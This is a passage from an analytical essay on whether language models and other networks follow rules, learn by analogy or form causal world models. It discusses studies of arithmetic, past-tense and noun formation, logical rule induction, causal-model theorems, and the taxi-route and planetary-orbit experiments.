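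Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to use abstraction. With the large numbers, however, the models failed mostly in applying the formula. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems, and OLMo-2-32B did so for about 78%. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214. Using those 191 formulas, it got 181 answers right with the ordinary numbers and 90 with the large ones. Arithmetic with 13-digit numbers is hard without a calculator, and the models had at most 1,024 tokens for it.

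A test with stated sequences of operations, such as adding two numbers and squaring the result, more clearly separates writing the correct expression from calculating its value. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer immediately, it gave the correct algebraic expression 83.8% of the time but the correct number only 27.5% of the time. It got 99.6% of single operations right. When the prompt listed the operations and asked for the intermediate results, it got 97.2% of the numbers right.

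The researchers also gave ten models geometrical rules and asked 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on one line. The models' scores ranged from 0.6% to 80%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its answers were both correct and supported by sound working. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% correctly, and 61.6% of its answers met both conditions. Its score was only slightly higher than OLMo-2-32B's, but there was much stronger evidence that it had used the rules.

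For repetition, the models had to add two numbers column by column, following a supplied rule, and record the state of the calculation after each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit sums. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with the correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps gave a zero for every digit of the answer, and its last recorded state implied a total of 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched its final recorded state, so it must usually have found the answer by a process other than the one it wrote down.

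These tests are more informative than a single score because they show where a model goes wrong. But Kripke's argument still applies, because even if a model passed all of them, its answers would be a finite set that fits more than one rule.

### The same argument about people

Kripke's sceptic challenges a person, but his argument doesn't depend on what that person is made of. If a finite record showed that networks do not follow rules, it would show the same about every person. Underdetermination therefore can't support the contrast between people and networks in the four-premise argument.

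In Kripke's own solution, other speakers in the woman's community are entitled to say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Barman and colleagues think this solution suits people better than models, because other speakers continue to correct a person, while a test only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements. But they add that the practice of correction determines which answers count as correct without explaining what ability produces them. The dispute about networks is about that ability, so the difference in how answers are corrected doesn't help settle it.

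Knowing how a system works can rule out some of the rules that its answers leave open. A proof by He and Wu shows this for certain learners. If a learner's next step depends on a quantity that grows with the input, such as a symbol's position, there is always another possible learner that matches it on every training example but differs on some longer input. If each step depends only on a fixed, finite set of situations, enough examples settle what the learner will do at every length its memory can hold. Their procedure for reversing strings has eight such situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols. A researcher can use this result only after establishing that the learner is of the second kind, which its answers alone cannot show.

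### Degrees of support

Underdetermination rules out proof, but evidence can still make one hypothesis much more probable than another. By Bayes' rule, for two hypotheses A and B,

odds of A after the result = odds of A before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

Plus and quus predict the same answers for numbers below 57, so those answers never change the odds between them, and our preference for plus comes from what we believed beforehand. A person is extremely unlikely to be using quus, but a network that has only seen sums of up to 15 digits may well have learned a function that adds up to 15 digits and then fails. Networks like the text-only Llama model have done this. Testing a few 20-digit sums would distinguish that function from addition.

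A decline in accuracy separates the main hypotheses much less well. Suppose that a similarity-based mechanism and noisy rule execution are equally likely before a test. Suppose also that a decline has a probability of 0.95 under the first and 0.80 under the second, because the unfamiliar problems are longer and a noisy rule makes more mistakes on them. These numbers are only illustrative. If accuracy declines, the probability of the similarity-based mechanism becomes

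0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The researcher has learned almost nothing from the decline. A flat curve would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.05 under the similarity hypothesis and 0.20 under the noisy rule, so it would have lowered the probability of similarity to 20%. Adding a third hypothesis makes the decline even less useful. If a patchwork of heuristics starts out as likely as each of the other two and also predicts a decline with probability 0.95, then after the decline similarity and the patchwork are at 35% each and the noisy rule is at 30%.

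With only the first two hypotheses, a single result with a probability of 0.9 under similarity and 0.1 under the noisy rule would raise the probability of similarity from 50% to 90%. Reaching 90% through declines alone would take 13 independent declines in a row. Thirteen tests that all use longer problems as the unfamiliar ones would not be independent, because a noisy rule would produce a decline in every one for the same reason.

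## Tests on which rules and analogies give different answers

Finding a question to which the rival mechanisms give different answers is a quicker way to separate two hypotheses than collecting thirteen independent declines. For 47 + 85, the similarity-based mechanism described earlier most often gives 131, while a column adder that drops the carry gives 122. Both answers are wrong, so a score that records only whether each answer is correct loses the difference between them.

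Linguists have long experience with tests of this kind. They ask people to inflect invented words, which nobody can have memorised.

### The past tense of invented verbs

Many English speakers judge that the past tense of the invented verb "spling" should be "splang", perhaps because "spling" resembles "sing", "ring" and "sink". The regular ending -ed seems more likely to come from a rule, since speakers can add it to almost any verb.

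In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned to predict past tenses from present-tense forms without symbolic rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a mostly critical reply in 1988. *A Phonologist's View of the Past Tense Controversy* (Hayes, 2000) reports their finding that the network's most conspicuous failures were on forms that would need a rule, such as the invented verb "ploamph".

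McClelland and Patterson set out the two sides' opposite predictions about regular verbs in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If -ed comes from a rule, it should apply uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like. If it comes from associations between similar words, people should accept it more readily for verbs that sound like many regular ones.

Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns*, tested how people form the past tense of invented verbs. People gave irregular past tenses more often the more a verb sounded like existing irregular verbs. According to the summary in Eddington (2000), *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, regular past tenses showed no such correlation. Prasada and Pinker inferred two mechanisms: a memory for irregular verbs that extends to new verbs by analogy, and a default process that adds the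 regular suffix to any verb regardless of its sound.

Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, then found graded effects for regular verbs as well. For example, English verbs that end in the last sound of "laugh", "kiss" or "push" are all regular, and people gave higher ratings to the regular past tense of invented verbs with such endings. Albright and Hayes accounted for the ratings with a model that consists entirely of rules, even though these effects seem to favor analogy.

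*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* had introduced their learning program, which compares pairs of words and turns what they share into a rule. From "kiss, kissed" and "pass, passed" it can form a rule for verbs that end in an s sound, and "laugh, laughed" lets it form a broader one. Each rule gets a confidence score based on how often it is right among the verbs it covers. Suppose the program is trained on 4,000 verbs, of which 3,800 are regular, including all 350 with these endings. The general rule "add -ed" is right for 95% of the verbs it covers, and the narrower rule for those 350 verbs is right for 100%. The program will therefore give "wissed" a higher confidence score than "splinged", even though each rule is an operation on a variable.

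Graded judgements are therefore compatible with rules, though not with a single rule that applies with equal confidence everywhere. In the 2003 study, the rules fitted people's ratings better than an analogical model did.

### Turning invented adjectives into nouns

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used the same two kinds of model to study a network. They point out that regular grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, can't distinguish rules from analogies because both predict the same answers, so they looked at how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending.

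The network was GPT-J, which has six billion weights and is one of the few large language models with public training data. Hofmann and colleagues trained Albright and Hayes's rule learner and the Generalized Context Model on the adjectives and nouns in that data. The rule learner applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The Generalized Context Model uses the ending whose known adjectives have the greater total similarity to the new word. Each model had two versions, one counting every known word once and the other counting it as often as it occurred.

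The test consisted of 200 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "friquish", 50 for each of the four endings. Neither the adjectives nor the possible nouns occurred in the training data. For each adjective, the researchers used 12 prompts to check which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending of the adjective | Rules, each word counted once | Rules, weighted by frequency | Similarity, each word counted once | Similarity, weighted by frequency |
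|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four models tied on -able and -ish because they always gave the same answers. On the other two endings, the frequency-weighted similarity model came closest to GPT-J. For example, both rule models turned "pepulative" into "pepulativity", because the most reliable rule that fits the word gives -ity after -tive. Among known nouns formed from adjectives in -lative, those in -ity also outnumber those in -ness, by 88 to 27. But the close neighbour "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the frequency-weighted similarity model chose -ness, as did GPT-J.

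In their 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues wrote that their findings "refute" the hypothesis that rules are involved in how GPT-J forms these nouns. The table alone cannot support so strong a claim. The similarity model leads the best rule model by 2.6 points on -ive, which is not statistically significant, and by 4.6 points on -ous, which is. These leads amount to one or two words in 50. When the models count each word once, the rules match GPT-J better on both endings. The evidence therefore supports only the combination of similarity and frequency, and how the models count words matters about as much as whether they use rules or similarity.

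The lead looks even smaller when the models are compared word by word. They agreed on only 54% of the -ive and -ous words. Where two models choose different endings, GPT-J's choice must match one of them. If the 54% figure holds for the two frequency-weighted models, their scores in the table imply that GPT-J matched the similarity model on about 56% of the disputed words and the rule model on 44%. (If the figure counts only words on which all four models agreed, the similarity model's share could be somewhat higher.) GPT-J thus tended toward similarity, but a network that relied purely on this kind of similarity would match the similarity model every time.

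The rule learner is also only one of many possible rule-based mechanisms. It answers with its single most reliable rule, whereas a set of heuristics could combine several. A rule that adjectives in -pulative take -ness would have given GPT-J's answer for "pepulative". The narrower rules become, the more they behave like stored examples, and the less well this kind of test can distinguish the two.

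### Word frequency and stored forms

Hofmann and colleagues had a second argument, meant to rule out even a mixed account in which GPT-J uses a rule for regular endings and analogy for the rest. On such theories, people don't store regular forms, because they can always rebuild them. How often someone has encountered "selfishness" should therefore make no difference.

To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns, the one in -ity or the one in -ness, occurs in GPT-J's training data. They measured the model's confidence by how much more probable it made that noun than the alternative. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur at most ten times. This held for all ten adjective endings they tried and for every prompt, and the effect was larger for endings with more competition between -ity and -ness.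 The researchers conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

The result is good evidence that GPT-J has stored many regular nouns, but a model can store a form and also have a rule for it. Someone who has memorized 12 × 12 = 144 will answer faster and more confidently than for 12 × 13, and can still multiply. Training also encourages a language model to store frequent words, because it rewards giving them higher probabilities. The frequency effect is therefore evidence against a theory in which rules make storage unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-J handles a word it has never seen. The best evidence on that question is the modest lead in the table.

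The same researchers asked 22 native speakers about the invented adjectives. The similarity model that counts each word once matched the majority's answers most often, on 76% of the -ive words and 64% of the -ous words. The corresponding rule learner matched them on 72% and 56%, GPT-J on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues think that people generalise from the number of different words that show a pattern, while language models depend too heavily on how often each word occurs.

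The figures for GPT-4 are weaker evidence of this than they look, because 42 matches in 100 is not clearly different from chance. The researchers also had to ask GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities, and asking directly can miss knowledge that the probabilities reveal. The headline of the University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, attributes the finding to ChatGPT, but the detailed evidence against rules concerns GPT-J, a small model by current standards.

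More recently, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) compared languages using invented words. The finding in its title doesn't favour either a rule learner or a similarity-based one, because a larger community of speakers usually means more text to learn from, which would help both.

### Coloured shapes, prompts and weights

Researchers studying natural languages have to search for words on which rules and analogies give different answers, but they can design artificial categories to produce such cases. Dasgupta and colleagues did this with the green circle described earlier.

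For that circle, the colour rule gives "dax", while overall resemblance supports "dax" and "fep" about equally. The rule therefore predicts that ten separately trained networks will all answer "dax". If each network were instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the others, the chance of all ten answering "dax" would be 1 in 1,024.

A learner might also answer "fep" because it finds shape easier to learn than colour, as people tend to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added a condition in which all the "dax" examples are green diamonds and all the "fep" examples are purple circles. Colour and shape then predict the name equally well, and neither a rule nor a comparison with examples favours one over the other. A learner with no bias would call the green circle "dax" 50% of the time, so one that does so only 30% of the time has a bias of 0.2 towards shape. Without this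 condition, a preference for shape could be mistaken for reliance on stored examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues don't treat rules as always better. A learner that applies one rule everywhere will make errors like a child's "goed" for "went", so it will do badly on data with many rare exceptions.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues applied this protocol to transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022). A transformer can get the examples during training, which changes its weights, or in the prompt, which doesn't. In transformers trained on artificial stimuli, generalisation from the weights was closer to rule-based, and generalisation from the prompt relied largely on comparison with the examples. But in language models trained on ordinary text, generalisation from the prompt was substantially rule-based, and more so in larger models.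 Chan and colleagues suggested that models learn this from language, because a few features of a sentence often determine what comes next. When they trained transformers on artificial data with that property, generalisation from the prompt became more rule-based.

These results show that the same weights can support both rule-based and analogy-based generalisation, depending on where the information comes from and what the network learned before. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether a network as a whole is a rule follower or a pattern matcher. Fine-tuning a language model produced a different result in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, where Han and McClelland gave people and models the same new material. People generalised robustly from it, while fine-tuned models largely failed to.

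### Logical rules learned from examples

The choice between "dax" and "fep" depends on one feature. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used more complicated rules from an experiment that other researchers had run on people. Participants saw small sets of objects, said which objects were "wudsy", and learned the right answers after each set. Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, such as "blue or small", and 78 also depend on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object". The language models got the objects as text.

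On the 34 simpler rules, several models did about as well as people. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because three sizes, three colours and three shapes make only 27 different objects. A participant sees about 75 objects in total, so most of the 27 come up more than once. The table also gives the expected score for a lookup table that stores the label of each object after its first appearance and labels new objects at random, assuming all 27 are equally common.

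| Solver | Whole list | Last quarter of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (expected) | 82% | 95% |
| People | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.8% | 98.7% |

In the last quarter, memory alone would beat the average person. The scores for the whole list are more informative, because they include many objects that the solver had not seen before. GPT-4's lead of nearly nine points over the lookup table shows that it generalised to some of these, though a similarity-based mechanism could do that too. (The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* gives 90.8% as GPT-4's score for the last quarter, but it is the score for the whole list.)

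A lookup table would not work for the other 78 rules, where the same object can be "wudsy" in one set but not in another. On these rules, GPT-4 scored 73.7% in the last quarter, Gemma-7B 78.4% and people 79.2%.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each set. On the simpler rules, 96.3% of its labels matched the rule it had just stated. But its last rule fitted all the evidence in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian model that searches through combinations of logical operators. When the true rule was "circle and not blue", GPT-4 gave "green or yellow circle", which picks out the same objects. When it was "blue or small", GPT-4 gave "small triangle or rectangle", which fits 70% of the labels.

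On the rules that involve other objects, GPT-4's final answers were all wrong, and none referred to the rest of the set. GPT-4 seemed to string together features of earlier "wudsy" objects. For example, when the rule was "the only blue object", it answered "small blue rectangle or triangle". Such an answer has the form of a rule but reads like a summary of stored examples, so calling it "rule-based" is not very informative. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, but nobody knows, because the people in the original experiment described their rules too vaguely to compare.

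In *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026), Roman Feiman says the more interesting question is how similarly people and models arrive at a rule. To find out, the Brown team compared their answers object by object. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's responses and tested it on new lists of objects. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how likely people were to call each object "wudsy", significantly more than the Bayesian model. Another copy, fine-tuned on the correct answers, was right more often but accounted for only 57.6%. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that this copy was the worse model of people.

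The close match is partly a product of training, since the researchers had fine-tuned Gemma to imitate people. They had good reason to do so, because the Bayesian model had also been fitted to human data. To check whether Gemma had merely learned tricks for particular rules, they left 20 of the 112 rules out of the fine-tuning, and its match with people on those rules did not get significantly worse. But the omitted rules shared components with the others. On two rules with a new component, whether a shape has the most common or the least common colour, fine-tuning hardly helped.

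This pattern is hard to explain by memorised answers to whole rules. It fits a network that reuses parts such as "not" and "or", but doesn't show what those parts are. Loo and colleagues say that Gemma's advantage over the Bayesian model could come from more human-like logical concepts, a more human-like way of revising a guess, or both. They say that studying the network's internals would give better evidence.

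### Invented languages

All these experiments give the solver examples, so it can always rely on similarity to them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave no examples in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and asked models to write in or translate into them. A model that relies on familiar word patterns should then often get the answer wrong.

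They argue against the claim that simple statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. They ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model with and without its thinking mode, 50 times each on every rule. For every rule they have analysed so far, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched a complicated answer key exactly. Mentioning an unusual feature in a prompt might by itself make that feature more likely in the output, so they also compared prompts that only mention a feature with prompts that tell the model to use it.

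The exact translations are the strongest part of this evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, strange sentence by following familiar word patterns. A general shift in the right direction is weaker evidence, since a mixture of partial rules could cause it. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, everything in their study counts as pattern matching. Their test rules out a mechanism that works only with surface patterns, but not one that compares the meaning of an instruction with the meanings of instructions in the training data.

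The prompts also state each rule in full, so the test measures whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it can find one. With the "wudsy" objects, GPT-4 had to find the rule itself, and it often labelled the objects correctly while giving the wrong rule.

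## What success under changed conditions proves about causal models

Success in many different settings can be much stronger evidence of what a model has learned than a good score in one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that a system must have learned which variables in its environment affect which if it makes nearly the best choices under a large enough range of changes to that environment.

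### Two diseases and one drug

A causal model represents which variables affect which, in enough detail to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Such a change is called an intervention. One of Richens and Everitt's examples is a doctor who treats patients for two diseases that nobody can observe directly.

Suppose that 40% of patients have both disease X and disease Y, 40% have neither, 10% have only X and 10% have only Y. Two causal models fit these figures exactly. In one, X causes Y. Half of all patients get X, and Y then develops in 80% of those with X and 20% of those without it. In the other, Y causes X, with the same percentages the other way round. More records from the same population would not distinguish the models, because both predict the same mix of records.

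The models predict different results if someone prevents X in every patient, an intervention written do(X = 0). The share of patients with Y falls to 20% if X causes Y, but stays at 50% if Y causes X. Records of patients who happen not to have X can't distinguish the models, since 20% of those patients have Y under either one.

Now the doctor must decide whether to give everyone a drug against Y. A patient with Y gains 7 points from the drug, and a patient without Y loses 3. If the chance of Y is p, the average benefit is 7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3. The doctor should give the drug when p is 50%, since the average benefit is +2, and withhold it when p is 20%, since the average is −1. Regret is how far a choice falls short, on average, of the best one available. If X really causes Y, a doctor who believes the reverse will keep giving the drug after someone has prevented X, with a regret of 1 point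 per patient.

### Reading a causal model from choices

An observer who sees only the doctor's decisions can work out p from them. The method is to find a mixture of interventions at which the best choice switches. With probability q, someone prevents X and leaves Y alone. Otherwise, someone prevents X and gives the patient Y. The doctor knows q, but not which of the two happened to a particular patient. The average benefit of the drug is then

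q(10p − 3) + 7(1 − q)

where p is the chance of Y after X has been prevented. A doctor who knows that X causes Y gives the drug when q is 0 and withholds it when q is 1. By trying different values, the observer finds that the doctor switches at q = 0.875. The two choices must be equally good at that point, so the expression equals zero, which gives p = 0.2.

The observer then repeats the procedure with X present in every patient, this time mixing in cases where someone prevents Y. The doctor switches at q = 0.375, which gives p = 0.8. Since the chance of Y depends on what someone does to X, the doctor's choices fit a model in which X causes Y. Richens and Everitt's worked example reverses which choice is best on each side of the switching point, but their general proof has the choices in the correct order. In their version, the drug's benefit depends on both diseases, and four switching points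 determine the whole model.

Their first theorem extends this to any finite number of variables. Let σ be a change to the environment, Σ the set of all mixtures of the permitted interventions, and π*σ the best way of choosing after σ. For almost every decision task that meets the theorem's conditions,

{π*σ for every σ in Σ} determines G and P

The graph G shows which variables directly affect which, and P gives their probabilities. Both cover every variable that affects the outcome, directly or indirectly. "Almost" excludes coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but never its average.

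Real agents make mistakes, so the second theorem only requires an expected benefit within δ of the best after every change in Σ. The observer can then recover approximate probabilities P′ such that

|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v. The error limit γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

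In the drug example, a doctor with a regret of up to 0.5 points could switch anywhere between q = 0.81 and q = 0.94. The observer would estimate the chance of Y to be between 14% and 25% when X is prevented and, by the same calculation, between 69% and 96% when X is present. The ranges don't overlap, so the doctor's choices would still show that X affects Y. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two variables. When they allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in benefit between the two choices, their method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

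### What it means to have a causal model

The theorems show that an observer could calculate a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains anything like one. Richens and Everitt call the choices and the model "informationally equivalent", which leaves the agent's internal form open. A doctor could make all the right decisions from a card that lists the switching points, without thinking about causes, because the observer does the algebra that recovers the causal model.

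Such a card soon becomes too large to be practical as the number of variables grows. With 20 yes-or-no variables, someone can leave each one alone, set it to yes, set it to no or reverse it, which gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures. The causal model needs at most 160 probabilities if each variable has at most three direct causes. As with Block's conversation machine, the size makes a table unlikely but doesn't rule out a patchwork of heuristics.

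### The conditions and real benchmarks

Richens and Everitt's theorems don't apply to addition, because they require a task in which the best choice depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. The question 47 + 85 contains everything that determines the right answer, so 132 is the best response however common other sums are. The same is true of a cipher with a stated shift, or a sum with a stated base. A perfect score on such tasks may be good evidence of a rule, but not because of these theorems, which are about tasks like diagnosis, where something that matters is hidden from the agent.

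Even for diagnosis, the theorems require success under far more changes than any ordinary benchmark tests. They consider only local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it, reversing it or adding a constant. But the agent must choose well under every mixture of these interventions, on every variable that affects the outcome, including those it cannot see. A researcher who tests a diagnostic model at three new hospitals has tested it under three changes, and probably doesn't know which variables they affected.

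Benchmarks also report averages, while the theorems require low regret after each change. A model that is always right in 19 conditions and always wrong in the twentieth averages 95%, but the twentieth may be the only one in which the best choice depends on which of the two causal directions is correct.

The agent in the theorems knows what has changed. The theorems also apply to an agent that succeeds without that information, because it could succeed with it too, by ignoring it. The condition matters more for interpreting failures, since a doctor who has not heard that X has been prevented may give the wrong treatment despite having the right causal model.

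Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the outcome. This is usually true when a network labels an image, but not when it plays a game, steers a robot or treats patients over several visits. Richens and Everitt expected that the condition could be relaxed.

### Agents that change their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do affect their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every such goal. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of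 at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again relies on choices between alternatives. For example, an observer could ask the agent to make a machine pay out either at most three times in ten attempts or more than three. The agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and repeating the test with numbers other than three narrows down the probability of a payout.

Suppose the transition probability P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is then at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000 steps. Even if the agent succeeds only 10% as often as the best one, the error is below 0.08 for goals of 1,000 steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

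The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which is narrower than a full account of what causes what. GPT-6 Astra's wins on ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the theorem's setting than a test of addition is. However, the theorem assumes an agent that succeeds at many different goals in the same environment, and each ARC-AGI-3 game comes with its own goal.

### Speed of adaptation

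In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested a different way to detect causal structure, by measuring how fast a model adapts after an intervention. Suppose X causes Y and a vaccine cuts the share of patients with X from 50% to 20%. A model with the right causal direction needs to change only that number, while a model in which Y causes X has to change three: the share of patients with Y falls from 50% to 32%, the share with X among those who have Y falls from 80% to 50%, and the share with X among those who don't have Y falls from 20% to 6%. The right model should therefore need fewer new cases to adapt.

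Le Priol and colleagues (2020) analysed this idea mathematically in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They found that the right model has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause. When the intervention is on the effect, the advantage can disappear, and in some situations the wrong model adapts faster. The advantage disappears, for example, if a new infection gives Y to half of all patients regardless of X, because both models then have to make the same two changes, from 80% to 50% and from 20% to 50%.

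Their analysis compares two small models that differ only in causal direction. Networks differ in many other ways that affect how fast they learn, including their earlier training. Zhao and colleagues' networks recovered quickly after a little extra data, but because of these other differences, that is not evidence that the networks had a causal model.

### Valid routes and an incoherent map

A network can succeed under familiar conditions without learning much about what generates its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after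 small random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks.

All three kinds of network gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for new pairs of origin and destination, and nearly every next turn they predicted was legal. But a network can pass a test of single turns after learning almost nothing about the street map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

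They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. The "compression" score measures how well a network's predictions follow this rule. Some continuations are valid in one situation but not in another, and the "distinction" score measures how many of these the network correctly identifies. They also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

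| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The random-walk network's share of valid routes fell to 51% when 75% of turns were replaced. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the network's routes. It included streets in physically impossible directions and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

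In the table, the network that handled detours best also did best on the tests of its map, which fits the idea behind Richens and Everitt's theorems. But neither theorem covers the taxi networks. The first excludes tasks in which decisions change the agent's situation. The second guarantees nothing for goals of one step, and reaching a single destination counts as one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time from the network's internal activity. They found that the network contains an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies the current intersection, especially late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of its training data but 5.4% of the positions in the test used to reconstruct the map. Vafa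 and colleagues' control could not rule out this explanation because it made random changes to correct routes, which don't imitate the effects of mistaking one intersection for another.

The low compression score is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the network's internal activity encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes. When they strengthened the network's signal for its current position, its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and its success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, which still leaves much of the failure unexplained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses the source of the problem by repeating the taxi test on trips that require planning no further ahead than the training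 trips did.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in these networks. The most likely reason is that the training data lacked variety. Vafa makes the same point about the board game Othello in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. He explains that random players show a network the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that a champion would never make. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced it into unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games remained nearly perfect.

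### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers wanted to know whether it had gone from Kepler's achievement, describing the shape of orbits, to Newton's, explaining them by a force:

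F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. They conclude that the network behaved as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks.

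The result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the simplest underlying law. It is weaker evidence that networks can't learn such laws, because the training didn't require this one. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, and the network needed only a good method for continuing ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

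The test may also have required information that the network could not get. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path depends very little on that mass. In principle, the network could infer the mass from how far the planet moves its sun. But Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the earth to the sun, and the network received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 times that distance. The comparison model, by contrast, was given the masses. Missing masses can't easily explain the whole failure, though, because a network that estimated the masses badly could still have learned that the force falls with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas contain no distance.

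### How many changes, and which ones

A tester needs a very large number of changes to recover a complete causal model without assumptions about its structure. If n yes-or-no variables all affect the outcome directly, Richens and Everitt's method examines each variable under every combination of the others. That is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, which comes to 4 for two variables, 5,120 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty, and each case requires a search for the switching point. Knowing beforehand that each variable has only a few possible causes would greatly reduce the number.

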